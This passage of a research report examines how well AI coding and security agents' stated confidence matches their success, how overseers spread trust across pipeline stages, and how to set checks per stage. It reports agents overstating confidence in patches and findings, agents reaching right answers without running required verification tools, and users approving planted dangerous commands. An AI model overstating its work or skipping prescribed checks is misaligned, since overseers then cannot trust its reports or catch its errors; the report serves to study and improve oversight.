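The instruction to look for bugs lowered all three models' estimates in the SWE-bench Pro experiment. It cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. It also raised the average cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

When most patches are incorrect, lowering every estimate improves calibration, so a more useful test is whether the estimates fell more for incorrect patches than for correct ones. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell almost equally, by 11 points on correct patches and 12 on incorrect ones, so an overseer could have got the same benefit by subtracting a fixed amount. Gemini's fell by 5 points on correct patches and 18 on incorrect ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. These wider gaps suggest that the search for bugs turned up real evidence, although with 100 tasks neither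 gap was statistically significant.

One patch for Open Library, an online book catalogue, shows how this can happen. The patch was supposed to make a new identifier appear in search results, and it added the identifier to the list of fields that the program retrieves. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of working, but it failed. The reviewer looking for bugs had followed the data further, found that a later function would drop the identifier, and given the patch a 25% chance.

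Asking the models to find bugs also made them agree less often. When they made ordinary predictions before the work began, all three agreed in 87% of tasks about whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When told to find bugs, they agreed in 44% of tasks and were right in 38% of those. An overseer who treated agreement between three companies' models as strong evidence would have been badly misled.

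### Confidence partway through a run

If an agent's confidence fell when a run started to go wrong, an overseer could stop the run early. Kaddour and colleagues asked agents to estimate their chance of success after a quarter, half and three quarters of the steps. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, which was below its success rate, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. But the averages for successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other, so the drop in confidence was little help in deciding which runs to stop.

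Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend in some models. They asked for a confidence estimate after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. The two studies used different models and questions. Agents in the other study also had instructions to look for signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured the drift on two other kinds of work. In one, agents had up to six steps to answer factual questions by searching. In the other, ALFWorld, they had up to 50 steps to carry out household tasks in a text simulation. The table shows the average predicted chance of success minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

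| Model and task | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household tasks | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household tasks | +30 | +83 |

This is partly because successful runs tend to finish early, so most runs that reach the late steps are failing, and the agents do not lower their forecasts enough. Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 estimates, but the increase appeared in all four cases.

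In the household tasks, the number of steps taken so far predicted failure better than the agents' own forecasts did. The step count had an AUROC of about 0.76 for both models, compared with 0.53 for Qwen's forecasts and 0.29 for Llama's. Llama's forecasts were worse than guessing, so an overseer who relied on them would have stopped the wrong runs. On the factual questions, Gemini's stated confidence ranked its runs better than the step count did, because the runs were all too short for the count to be useful.

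### Different tools and tasks

The tools an agent uses can also affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, either web search for factual questions or a program that runs code for mathematics problems. They compared its confidence on questions it got wrong both with and without the tool. Its average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 86% to 97% on one set of factual questions after training with search, but fell from 97% to 89% on one set of mathematics problems after training with code.

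A search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, whereas faulty code often produces an error message. In a security pipeline, reading documentation is like searching, and running a proof of concept (PoC) is like running code. The comparison is loose because the experiment changed both the tool and the type of question, and it used one very small model. A PoC that no longer triggers a crash may also raise confidence in a bad patch.

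*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. If that holds for agents, a pipeline with an easy stage and a hard one could produce the pattern in the two-stage example.

The best measure of a model's confidence can depend on the task. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) tested GPT-3.5, which is now very old, on several kinds of programming. The average token probability had a calibration error of 0.14 to 0.23 when the model wrote new functions, but about 0.7 when it repaired faulty ones. The probability of the whole output had errors of 0.63 to 0.71 for new functions, but only 0.25 to 0.28 for repairs. An overseer who chose the better measure for one of these tasks would have had the worse one for the other.

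### Uncertainty that gets lost between stages

A stage usually passes on its conclusion without indicating how uncertain it is. *LProp* (2026) warns that later stages may then treat a tentative judgement as fact and miss the chance to check it.

Suppose the photo viewer crashes on a long caption. The detection agent assigns a 60% probability to a missing length check as the cause and 40% to another function miscounting the characters, but it reports only the missing length check. The patching agent adds the check and, assuming the diagnosis is right, states 90% confidence in its patch. If the patch works only when the diagnosis is right, its chance of working is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%.

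If the report had included the 60%, the overseer could have worked this out. If it had also named the other possible cause, the patching agent could have tested the function that counts characters. *LProp* likewise points out that, in general, a later step cannot tell from a score what the alternatives were. Passing on the details does give the next agent a longer report to process.

Multiplying the confidence from each stage does not give a reliable figure for the whole job, because small errors compound. If the stated confidence is 90% at each of three stages, but each stage succeeds 75% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, multiplying the stated figures gives 73%, while the whole job succeeds 42% of the time. In a test by Lin and colleagues with chains of four questions, calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 on single questions grew to between 0.36 and 0.53 for the whole chain.

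Dependence between steps can also make a full run more likely to succeed than the rates for individual steps imply. In the household tasks, multiplying Qwen's actual success rates for the first 20 steps gave 49%, but 62% of runs got through all 20 without a mistake. Successes clustered in the same runs, as they did for the shallow and deep vulnerabilities in the first section.

Early mistakes were also hard to spot from the agent's confidence. In the household runs that contained a mistake, Qwen made its first one about a third of the way through, on average, and its stated confidence in that action averaged 86%. It recovered in 60% of those runs but completed the task in only 10%, mostly because it had used too many of its 50 steps recovering.

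### Detection and repair in one workflow

No published study seems to measure an agent's calibration at both detection and repair in the same workflow, so the two-stage example is hypothetical. Real agents may well be overconfident at both stages. The Ethereum Foundation's complaint that agents write up worthless findings as confidently as real ones is some evidence of this.

The nearest evidence comes from Siddiq and colleagues, who had three models write 36,000 pieces of Python code and asked how likely each piece was to work and, separately, how likely it was to be secure. All three models were worse calibrated on whether the code worked than on whether it was secure. Gemini 2.0 Flash's calibration error was about 0.43 on the first question and 0.16 on the second. The researchers suggest this is because many security flaws are visible in the code, while a program can fail due to missing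 files or settings that are not visible to the model.

For the security question, the models were told to assume that the code worked, but code that did not work was graded as insecure, so the two errors are not strictly comparable. The paper's tables also give different values for the security error. Still, the result shows that a model's confidence can be much further off for one property of an output than for another.

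The same study then selected code with low security confidence and had the models rewrite it, but they repaired at most 2.4% of it. Their calibration error also rose after the rewrite, from 0.47 to 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.20 to 0.49 for Gemini and from 0.22 to 0.74 for Qwen3-Coder-Next. In a separate test with 125 tasks based on known vulnerabilities in real projects, the models' confidence in their patches exceeded the actual success rate by about 70 points.

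This fits the idea that confidence is less reliable for repairs. However, the first judgement was about code the model had just written, which is different from deciding whether a suspected flaw in someone else's program is real. The models were also far weaker at repair than current agents, so the measured gap is out of date.

Lin and colleagues provide the clearest case of the same agent being both underconfident and overconfident. Late in the household tasks, the agents were underconfident about whether each action was correct and overconfident about whether they would complete the task. These estimates answer different questions about the same run rather than covering different stages, but raising or lowering both would have made one of them less accurate.

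Researchers could settle this question for security by recording an agent's confidence in each finding and each patch, having people check both, and calculating the calibration error for findings and patches separately.

### Recalibrating each stage

An overseer can use a record of past results to correct the agent's confidence scores. In the two-stage example, the overseer would replace a score of 80% with 96% for a finding and 64% for a patch. When the scores vary more, the overseer can fit a curve that relates confidence to the past success rate. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases.

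Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression can improve the ranking, because neither ever moves a lower-scored output above a higher-scored one. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, far below the 0.30 achieved by the search for bugs, but the reviews' AUROC would have stayed at 0.58. For Llama's household forecasts, isotonic regression cut the calibration error to nearly zero, but it gave every run almost the same score, which made the scores useless for choosing between runs.

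Ranking an agent's runs more accurately by their chance of success requires more information than its stated confidence. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), Zhang, Xiong and Wu of Salesforce summarised the token probabilities from an agent's whole run in 48 numbers, including measures of how much the probabilities varied within a step and how they changed between steps. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict success from these numbers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best version of the model had a calibration error of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.45 and 0.59 for the agent's stated confidence.

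The method needs token probabilities, which some companies do not provide, and the tests covered question answering and general research tasks, not software repair. The results are still a reason to recalibrate each stage separately. A version trained on short factual questions worked well on similar questions, but its calibration error on GPQA was 0.30, three times that of a version trained on GPQA. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, a version trained on seven sets of questions had a lower error than one trained on GAIA (0.12 against 0.14), though its ranking was slightly worse. A correction trained on pooled data may therefore be a reasonable start for a stage with few results of its own.

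Correcting a stage's confidence reliably takes a fair number of results. On the factual questions, Lin and colleagues found that 25 labelled runs improved calibration about three quarters of the time, and 200 almost always did. Estimating a success rate precisely takes more. If 32 of 50 patches at one confidence level were correct, the rate would be 64%, with a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 350 patches. In the laboratory test on AIxCC's flaws, reviewing about 110 patches took two person-weeks, so reviewing 350 for one confidence level at one stage would take more than six.

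Overseers also have to recalibrate scores against actual success. If an overseer recalibrated Codex's scores on PatchBench by whether its patches stopped the crash, the corrected scores would average 97%, although only 59% of the patches passed every check. Reviewers also have to check some low-scoring outputs, or the overseer will have no data on what the threshold discards.

Showing an agent its own record takes fewer resources but is less dependable. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine coding jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose each job so that the model had a 50% chance of completing it. The models could see how their earlier jobs had turned out, but at the end of the series all of them still predicted success more than half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to turn down about half the jobs and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting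 nearly as many as before and roughly broke even.

A record of one model's past predictions is an unreliable guide to a new model's. Before starting work, GPT-5.2-Codex overestimated its chance of success by 35 points on average and Gemini 3 Pro by 77, so a correction fitted to one would fail on the other. The error could also change with a new version from the same company, or if the same model were given a different prompt or editing tool.

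Cambronero and colleagues reduce the problem by ranking patches and accepting a fixed share of them, such as the top fifth. If a new model gives every patch a higher score, they still accept the same share. But if the new model's patches are worse, the accepted ones will be worse too, and the cutoff will not show the decline.

*Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and Fried, 2026) estimates the chance that a new agent with no record will succeed, using features of the task, such as the problem description and the code, and separate estimates for the model and the software around it. A company could use this method to get a provisional figure when it first combines a familiar model with familiar software. A completely new model would probably still need some results of its own.

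The record for patching can also go out of date when only the detection model changes. If the new model finds flaws that are harder to fix, the patching agent's patches may be correct less often at the same stated confidence. An overseer who upgrades one stage should check a fresh sample from every later stage before relying on the old confidence corrections.

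## How people spread trust over a system with good and bad parts

A record of how often each stage succeeds helps only if the overseer uses it. Many overseers have no record and rely on their general impression of an agent. Others have one but still let a failure at one stage affect how much they trust the next. Psychologists have studied this problem since the early 1990s, mostly with students who supervised simulated gauges, drones or factories. Studies of people supervising AI agents are much newer and rarely separate the stages.

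### Calibrated trust and specific trust

Much of this research uses definitions from a review, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does. An operator may trust a tool but not rely on it because they are too busy to switch it on.

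Trust is calibrated if it matches what the system can do. Its functional specificity is the degree to which a person's trust in each function reflects how well that function works, rather than how well the system works as a whole.

Trust can be calibrated on average without being specific to each part of a system. Suppose an agent reports 100 vulnerabilities, of which 90 are real, and writes 100 patches, of which 50 are correct. An overseer who expects any output to be right 70% of the time has the correct average but trusts the findings too little and the patches too much. This overseer has system-wide trust, which applies one level of trust to all parts. An overseer with component-specific trust would expect 90% of the findings and 50% of the patches to be right.

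People can also fall between the two. A simple way to describe this is

trust in a part = (1 − *w*) × the part's own success rate + *w* × the average success rate of all parts

where *w* is 0 for component-specific trust and 1 for system-wide trust. The table shows what happens if the overseer rechecks more outputs where trust is lower: 10% of them at a trust of 90%, 50% at a trust of 50%, and so on. The overseer picks the outputs at random, and every check on a wrong output catches the error.

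| | Findings checked | Patches checked | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component-specific trust (*w* = 0) | 10 | 50 | 26 |
| Halfway (*w* = 0.5) | 20 | 40 | 22 |
| System-wide trust (*w* = 1) | 30 | 30 | 18 |

The overseer makes 60 checks in every case. With system-wide trust, the overseer moves 20 of them from the patches, half of which are wrong, to the findings, a tenth of which are wrong.

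### The Keller and Rice experiment

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, asked which kind of trust people use when they have several automated aids. Their 36 participants monitored two gauges during a simulated drone flight while tracking a moving target, so they could not watch the gauges constantly. Each gauge had an aid that judged whether something was wrong, and the aids differed in reliability.

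Later researchers usually cite the journal article, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), often with the date 2010. According to Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, the aids in the article's experiment were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition. Participants could agree with an aid or ignore it.

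The two hypotheses make different predictions about a perfect aid paired with a faulty one. If trust is component-specific, people should trust the perfect aid the same amount however reliable the other aid is. If trust is system-wide, they should form one impression of the pair and apply it to both. With aids that are 100% and 75% reliable, they would judge each to be about 87.5% reliable, and so trust the perfect aid too little and the faulty one too much.

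The results supported system-wide trust. The faulty aid lowered trust in the reliable one, and Keller and Rice concluded that participants had combined their experience of both aids into a single estimate of reliability. But the sample was small and came from one university. With only two gauges, the faulty aid also made up half the system, so the study left open whether one bad part would matter as much among many good ones.

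### Four gauges, eight gauges and drones

Rice and Geels (2010) paired one imperfect aid with three perfect ones, removed the second task and again found system-wide trust. In a related experiment with four gauges, reported in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) gave some participants information and feedback about the aids. This improved their overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still largely fitted system-wide trust.

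Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) used eight gauges. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) describes a version in which one aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. Both false alarms and missed failures by the faulty aid reduced trust in the perfect aids, but false alarms reduced it more.

If the same is true of security agents, maintainers would lose more trust in an agent's other work if it sent them many false reports than if it missed many flaws. The difference might even be larger, because maintainers have to investigate a false report but may never learn about a missed flaw.

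Drone experiments were closer to the job of supervising agents. In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), 161 students supervised four simulated drones that labelled vehicles in photographs as friendly or enemy. The students could look at each photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking. For some students all four drones were always right, and for the others one of the four was right only 70% of the time. Half the students learned the drones' accuracy in advance and received feedback after every decision.

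Students with a faulty drone and no information gave all four drones similar trust ratings and checked their labels about equally often. Those with information rated the faulty drone lower than the others, which is closer to component-specific trust. But the information did little to reduce the faulty drone's effect on their performance. *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) apparently describes the same experiment and puts more emphasis on the information's limits. Even with it, students who had a faulty drone checked more labels and gave lower ratings to the drones that were always right.

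Recent studies have also found this effect. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, had participants monitor two drones while handling a collision-avoidance aid. Participants trusted and used a perfectly reliable drone less when the other drone had low reliability. Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, found that people were less willing to depend on a swarm of robots as more of its members broke down, even after accounting for the swarm's performance.

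### Experiments in which people kept the parts apart

The earliest studies had found the opposite. In the 1990s Lee and Moray asked people to run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. People could control each subsystem by hand or leave it to automation. According to the summary in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022), trust in the faulty subsystem could change without affecting trust in the other two.

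Experienced fighter pilots also judged the parts of a system separately. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports an experiment by Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues. Thirteen pilots flew six missions in a realistic cockpit simulator. On each mission, they watched four drones for errors and chose one to carry out a strike. Four of the missions included a faulty drone, but the pilots' trust in the other drones did not fall significantly. With only 13 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a small drop, and Lyons said that others needed to repeat it.

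Lopez and colleagues tried to design a system that would lead people to judge how far to trust each component separately. They gave 82 students a simulated smart home in which voice assistants could set the lights in four rooms. Half the students had one assistant for all four rooms, and the others had a different voice for each room. The assistants made no mistakes in the first 12 trials. After that, the living-room lights failed 40% of the time, while the lights in the other rooms kept working without errors.

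| | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in living room (0–100) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Average trust in other rooms (0–100) | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Trials in which students automated the living room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Average for the other rooms | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only for the living room. With one voice, trust in the other rooms rose, the reverse of what had happened with the gauges. Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust because the failure in one room coincided with changes in the others. The good rooms may have looked better next to a bad one. But the students had initially given a perfect system less than half marks, so they may just have been learning that the other rooms worked, as the researchers acknowledge. If so, the group with one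 voice ended up with the better-calibrated trust.

The voices also did not significantly affect how often students used each assistant. In both this experiment and Shaw's, changing the system affected people's trust ratings more than their behaviour. An overseer's stated opinion of an agent is therefore a poor substitute for a record of which outputs they accept and which they check.

### Feedback, boundaries, workload and experience

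Feedback seems to help people tell the parts apart to some extent. With feedback, trust ratings for the parts diverged in Shaw's experiment, and performance improved in the experiment with four gauges, but neither experiment found that feedback eliminated system-wide trust. Shaw's students received the accuracy figures and the feedback together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

Visible differences between components have not reliably led people to trust each one separately. In a 2018 experiment that Lopez and colleagues describe, people still showed system-wide trust when drones differed in colour, size and wing shape. Lyons gave drones different names and suggested that their abilities differed, but this had no clear effect on the pilots either. Labelling a pipeline's output as coming from the "detection agent" or the "patching agent" might work no better, especially if both agents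 write in the same style.

Workload alone cannot explain the results, though it could matter because busy people have less time to judge each part separately. Many of the experiments that found system-wide trust set time limits or added a second task, whereas the students in the smart home worked at their own pace. However, Rice and Geels found system-wide trust with a single task, and the pilots judged each drone separately while flying a demanding mission.

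Experience fits the results better. Lopez and colleagues identified only three studies that lasted several days, and all three were among the few to find component-specific trust. Most of the others gave students less than an hour with an unfamiliar system. The pilots were new to the simulated drones but had years of experience with aircraft. But fighter pilots differ from students in many other ways. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of experience by following the same people as they learned a system with good and bad parts.

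If experience is what matters, maintainers who have handled hundreds of AI reports should be better at judging findings and patches separately than a company that has just started using agents.

### When one failure is evidence about another part

System-wide trust was a mistake in the gauge and drone experiments because the researchers had set the reliability of each part separately, but real parts often share causes of failure. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people to imagine either an ordinary flight or one on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. Those who imagined the masks dropping had less trust in other devices on the plane, such as the autopilot and landing gear. A second survey, about a rental car with a faulty fuel warning light, had a similar result. People who felt more negatively about failing devices lost more trust, while age, income and education made no clear difference.

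Rice and colleagues treat the other devices as unrelated to the one that failed, but the same company maintains the masks and the landing gear, so a passenger might reasonably wonder what else the company had neglected. The surveys do not show whether people lost more trust than the failure justified.

The stages of an AI pipeline often share a model, and they always share the code under examination. Suppose half of an agent's projects are easy and half are hard. On easy projects, 95% of its findings and 80% of its patches are right, compared with 70% and 20% on hard ones. Before seeing any results, an overseer should expect 82.5% of the findings on a new project to be right. If the first patch is wrong, there is an 80% chance that the project is hard, and the expected rate for findings falls to 75%. If the first patch is right, the expected rate rises to 90%.

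Some spillover is therefore sensible when the stages tend to fail together. In this example, an overseer who ignored all findings after one bad patch would still be making a serious mistake, because three quarters of the findings would be right.

### The consultant experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports the best-known early experiment on people using AI with uneven abilities. The researchers gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group one of two kinds of work. Some had access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and others worked without AI.

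The first kind of work, which suited the model, was a series of 18 tasks in developing and marketing a new product. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced results that graders rated about 40% higher. The second was a business problem designed to look just as suitable but to mislead the model. The consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, and the right answer depended on combining spreadsheet figures with details from interviews. About 84% of those working without AI got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those using it.

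On the second problem, consultants who had received a short training session on how to use GPT-4 did worse than those who had used it without training. The general introduction evidently did not teach them where GPT-4 would fail, and it may have made them more willing to use it.

The experiment shows that people can rely on AI for work it does badly, even when they could do the work well themselves. Because different consultants did the two kinds of work, it does not show that good results on one task caused the misplaced trust on the other. Testing that would require giving both tasks to the same people and varying the order.

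GPT-4 is long out of date, so neither the gain nor the loss applies to current models. But the unevenness has persisted, as the gap between monitoring and serving code at OpenAI shows. Later evidence also suggests that knowing the subject helps people direct an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and had a model rate each user's grasp of the task. Novices' sessions ended in success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher, counting only successes backed by firm evidence such as passing tests. Expertise beyond basic competence added little further benefit.

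### Approving and interrupting coding agents

By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before most actions, such as running a command, but users could turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, found that people did this more often as they gained experience. According to Blockchain News, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

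Anthropic describes this as a move from reviewing each action to stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the second figure, noting that experienced users do not intervene much more often. The increase is also hard to interpret, because interruptions could rise even if people were paying no more attention. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, while a user who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt.

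The rise in automatic approval may not be entirely due to trust. Anthropic points out, in text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may have been changing a default setting they disliked. People who had a bad experience may also have stopped using the tool before reaching 750 sessions.

These figures cover whole sessions, so they cannot show whether people trusted the agent more at some stages than at others. Anthropic's later data come closer to showing this. In the sessions it analysed for the June study, people made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans Claude presents but only 3% of its requests to perform an action.

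People treat plans and actions differently, but not necessarily because they have matched their trust to the agent's record. A user may reject a good plan because it does not suit their goals. Most actions are routine, and a 97% approval rate would be reasonable if 97% of the actions were safe.

To test whether people were checking permission requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, so the text of the request usually contained enough information to recognise the danger. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

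The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most permission requests with the classifier. But the drop within sessions is a problem for any system that asks a person to approve a long series of mostly harmless outputs. The drop could reflect growing trust, fatigue or habit, which the experiment did not separate.

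Users' settings can also make their trust less specific than they intended. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain commands to run without asking for permission. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python. A user might add one to run a single harmless script, but a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, so the rule lets the agent do almost anything.

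### Undeserved credit and undeserved blame

Overseers of a security pipeline could make two opposite errors. An overseer who sees an agent find a serious vulnerability and prove it with a working PoC might too easily accept the agent's patch. One who has caught the agent writing a bad patch might ignore the next real vulnerability it reports.

System-wide trust can lead people to trust good parts too little and bad parts too much at the same time, and the number of good parts affects which error is larger. If one part is 70% reliable and another is perfect, trusting both at their average reliability puts trust in the good part 15 points too low and trust in the bad part 15 points too high. With seven perfect parts, trust in each is less than 4 points too low, but trust in the bad part is about 26 points too high. In a long pipeline with one weak stage, trusting that stage too much could therefore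 be the greater danger.

Studies of older automation provide far more evidence of undeserved blame. In the gauge and drone experiments, one faulty aid repeatedly reduced people's trust in perfect ones, and in some experiments people also used the good aids less or checked them more. There is less evidence of undeserved credit, because most of these experiments focused on the good parts. The clearest case is Shaw's experiment, in which students without information trusted a drone that was wrong 30% of the time about as much as three that were always right.

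No published experiment on AI agents seems to have varied the reliability of one stage and measured trust in another. In the consultant experiment, people relied too much on AI for a task it does badly, and in Anthropic's test, people approved a dangerous action after many safe ones. Both results are consistent with undeserved credit, but neither shows people trusting an agent's patches because its findings were good. That claim is an inference from research on older automation. Such misplaced trust would be a serious error, since many of the patches that stopped the crash on PatchBench were still wrong.

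The evidence that a bad patch leads people to ignore good findings is also indirect, and some maintainers seem to avoid this error. Curl's maintainers often had to write their own fixes because the proposed fixes were inadequate, but they kept investigating the findings. In Patch the Planet, Go's maintainers asked for bug reports without patches. They may have had other reasons, such as wanting to write their own code, but the arrangement lets them use an agent's findings without trusting its repairs. Both teams know their software well, and less experienced overseers might behave more like the students in the gauge experiments.

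To test for undeserved credit, researchers could show all reviewers the same patches, half of them wrong, after showing one group findings that were 95% correct and another group findings that were 60% correct. If the first group accepted more of the wrong patches, reviewers would have credited the patches for the accuracy of the findings. To test for undeserved blame, researchers would keep the findings the same and vary the quality of the patches shown before them. They would need to tell reviewers that separate agents produced the findings and the patches, because some spillover would be justified if one agent had done both.

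## Setting the checks for each stage

People's trust in one part of a system affects their trust in other parts, so an overseer may do better to decide in advance how much freedom an agent gets at each stage. This idea appears in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides the work of an automated system into gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. The paper proposes that designers choose the level of automation separately for each stage.

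### Levels of automation

Their scale for decisions and actions runs from 1, where a person does everything, to 10, where the computer acts and ignores the person. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it, and at level 7 the computer acts first and reports afterwards.

Designers choosing a level of automation first consider how it would affect the people involved, who may become overloaded, lose track of the situation, stop checking or forget their skills. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would do. For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues accepted high levels of automation for gathering and analysing information but wanted lower levels for risky decisions. In a security pipeline, an agent might search code unsupervised and submit patches for a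 person's approval, but not be allowed to release anything.

Experiments give this division some support. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a simulated flight in which a computer found and identified targets. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they kept control of the weapons than when the computer did everything. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2013) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation improved routine performance, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions.

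Jamieson and Skraaning object that the 18 experiments were too unlike complex work to guide its design, because complex systems behave in ways that nobody can predict from their parts. The objection applies to AI agents too, since reading a patch is very different from watching a gauge. The experiments are a reason to keep people involved in decisions, but an overseer can't use them to decide how many patches to read.

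### Judging answers and judging steps

Machine-learning researchers face a similar choice when they train models to reason. They can judge only the final answer (outcome supervision) or every step (process supervision).

Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, using school mathematics problems. Both produced about the same share of right answers, but correct reasoning required feedback on the steps or feedback from a model trained to imitate it. In their best system, 3.4% of the solutions with right answers contained faulty reasoning, down from 14.0% in the best earlier system.

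Lightman and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and trained one judge on about 800,000 human labels of individual steps and another on final answers. Each judge then picked the best of many solutions to each problem. The judge trained on steps picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the judge trained on final answers.

Labelling steps is expensive, so later work has tried to reduce it. In *OPV* (2025), a model condenses long reasoning into a short summary, which experts then check. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to label each step and then predict whether the answer is right, but rewards only the prediction. The step labels still improve because accurate labels help the model predict the outcome.

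That works only if the outcome depends on the steps, but an agent can be right by luck. *One Step at a Time* (2026) tested agents on several kinds of business procedure, including one modelled on banks' customer identity checks. In the identity-check procedure, agents reached 31% to 49% of their correct answers without running any of the prescribed verification tools. An agent that approves an honest customer without checking gets the right answer, but it would also approve a forger.

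Across all the procedures, 2.1% to 4.5% of trials were correct without the required checks. The rate fell to 0.2% to 0.3% when the agents received the procedure one step at a time, partly because the design let them work only on the current step.

Judging either an agent's individual steps or its finished work can improve results. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used the same verification method for both. Having the verifier choose among finished attempts raised the success rate from 23.5% to 33.0% on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming problems. When the verifier instead chose each action, agents succeeded more often as the number of candidate actions grew. The two tests used different tasks, so they do not show which approach is better.

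Individual actions are often hard to judge because, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out, whether an action was correct may become clear only from the eventual outcome. An agent that opens an irrelevant file may have wasted its time or ruled out a possible cause of the problem. A whole stage is easier to judge because it has its own output and test of success.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* also favours programmed checks over trained judges, because the programs need no labelled steps and are harder to game. Programs can check more than whether code compiles. The checker in *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) verifies the arithmetic in answers about financial reports and the source of each figure, without being given the correct answer. But no simple program can determine whether a patch has removed the root cause of a vulnerability.

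### OpenSSF's advice

In October, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) published a guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI. The guide divides the work into identifying possible vulnerabilities, removing duplicates, validating, triaging, fixing, verifying the fixes, reporting, releasing and deploying.

The guide advises developers to validate findings in a separate step from the search. An agent that does both at once often dismisses real vulnerabilities. These mistakes are harder to notice than the false reports that burden maintainers, because nobody sees the dismissed findings. A separate validator lets the first agent report anything suspicious.

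Because results vary between runs, OpenSSF also recommends repeating the search with several approaches until it stops finding anything useful. Patches need automated tests and human review before anyone merges them, and risky actions need a person's approval. Developers should turn every fixed vulnerability into a permanent test, which adds a check on later patches with little extra work.

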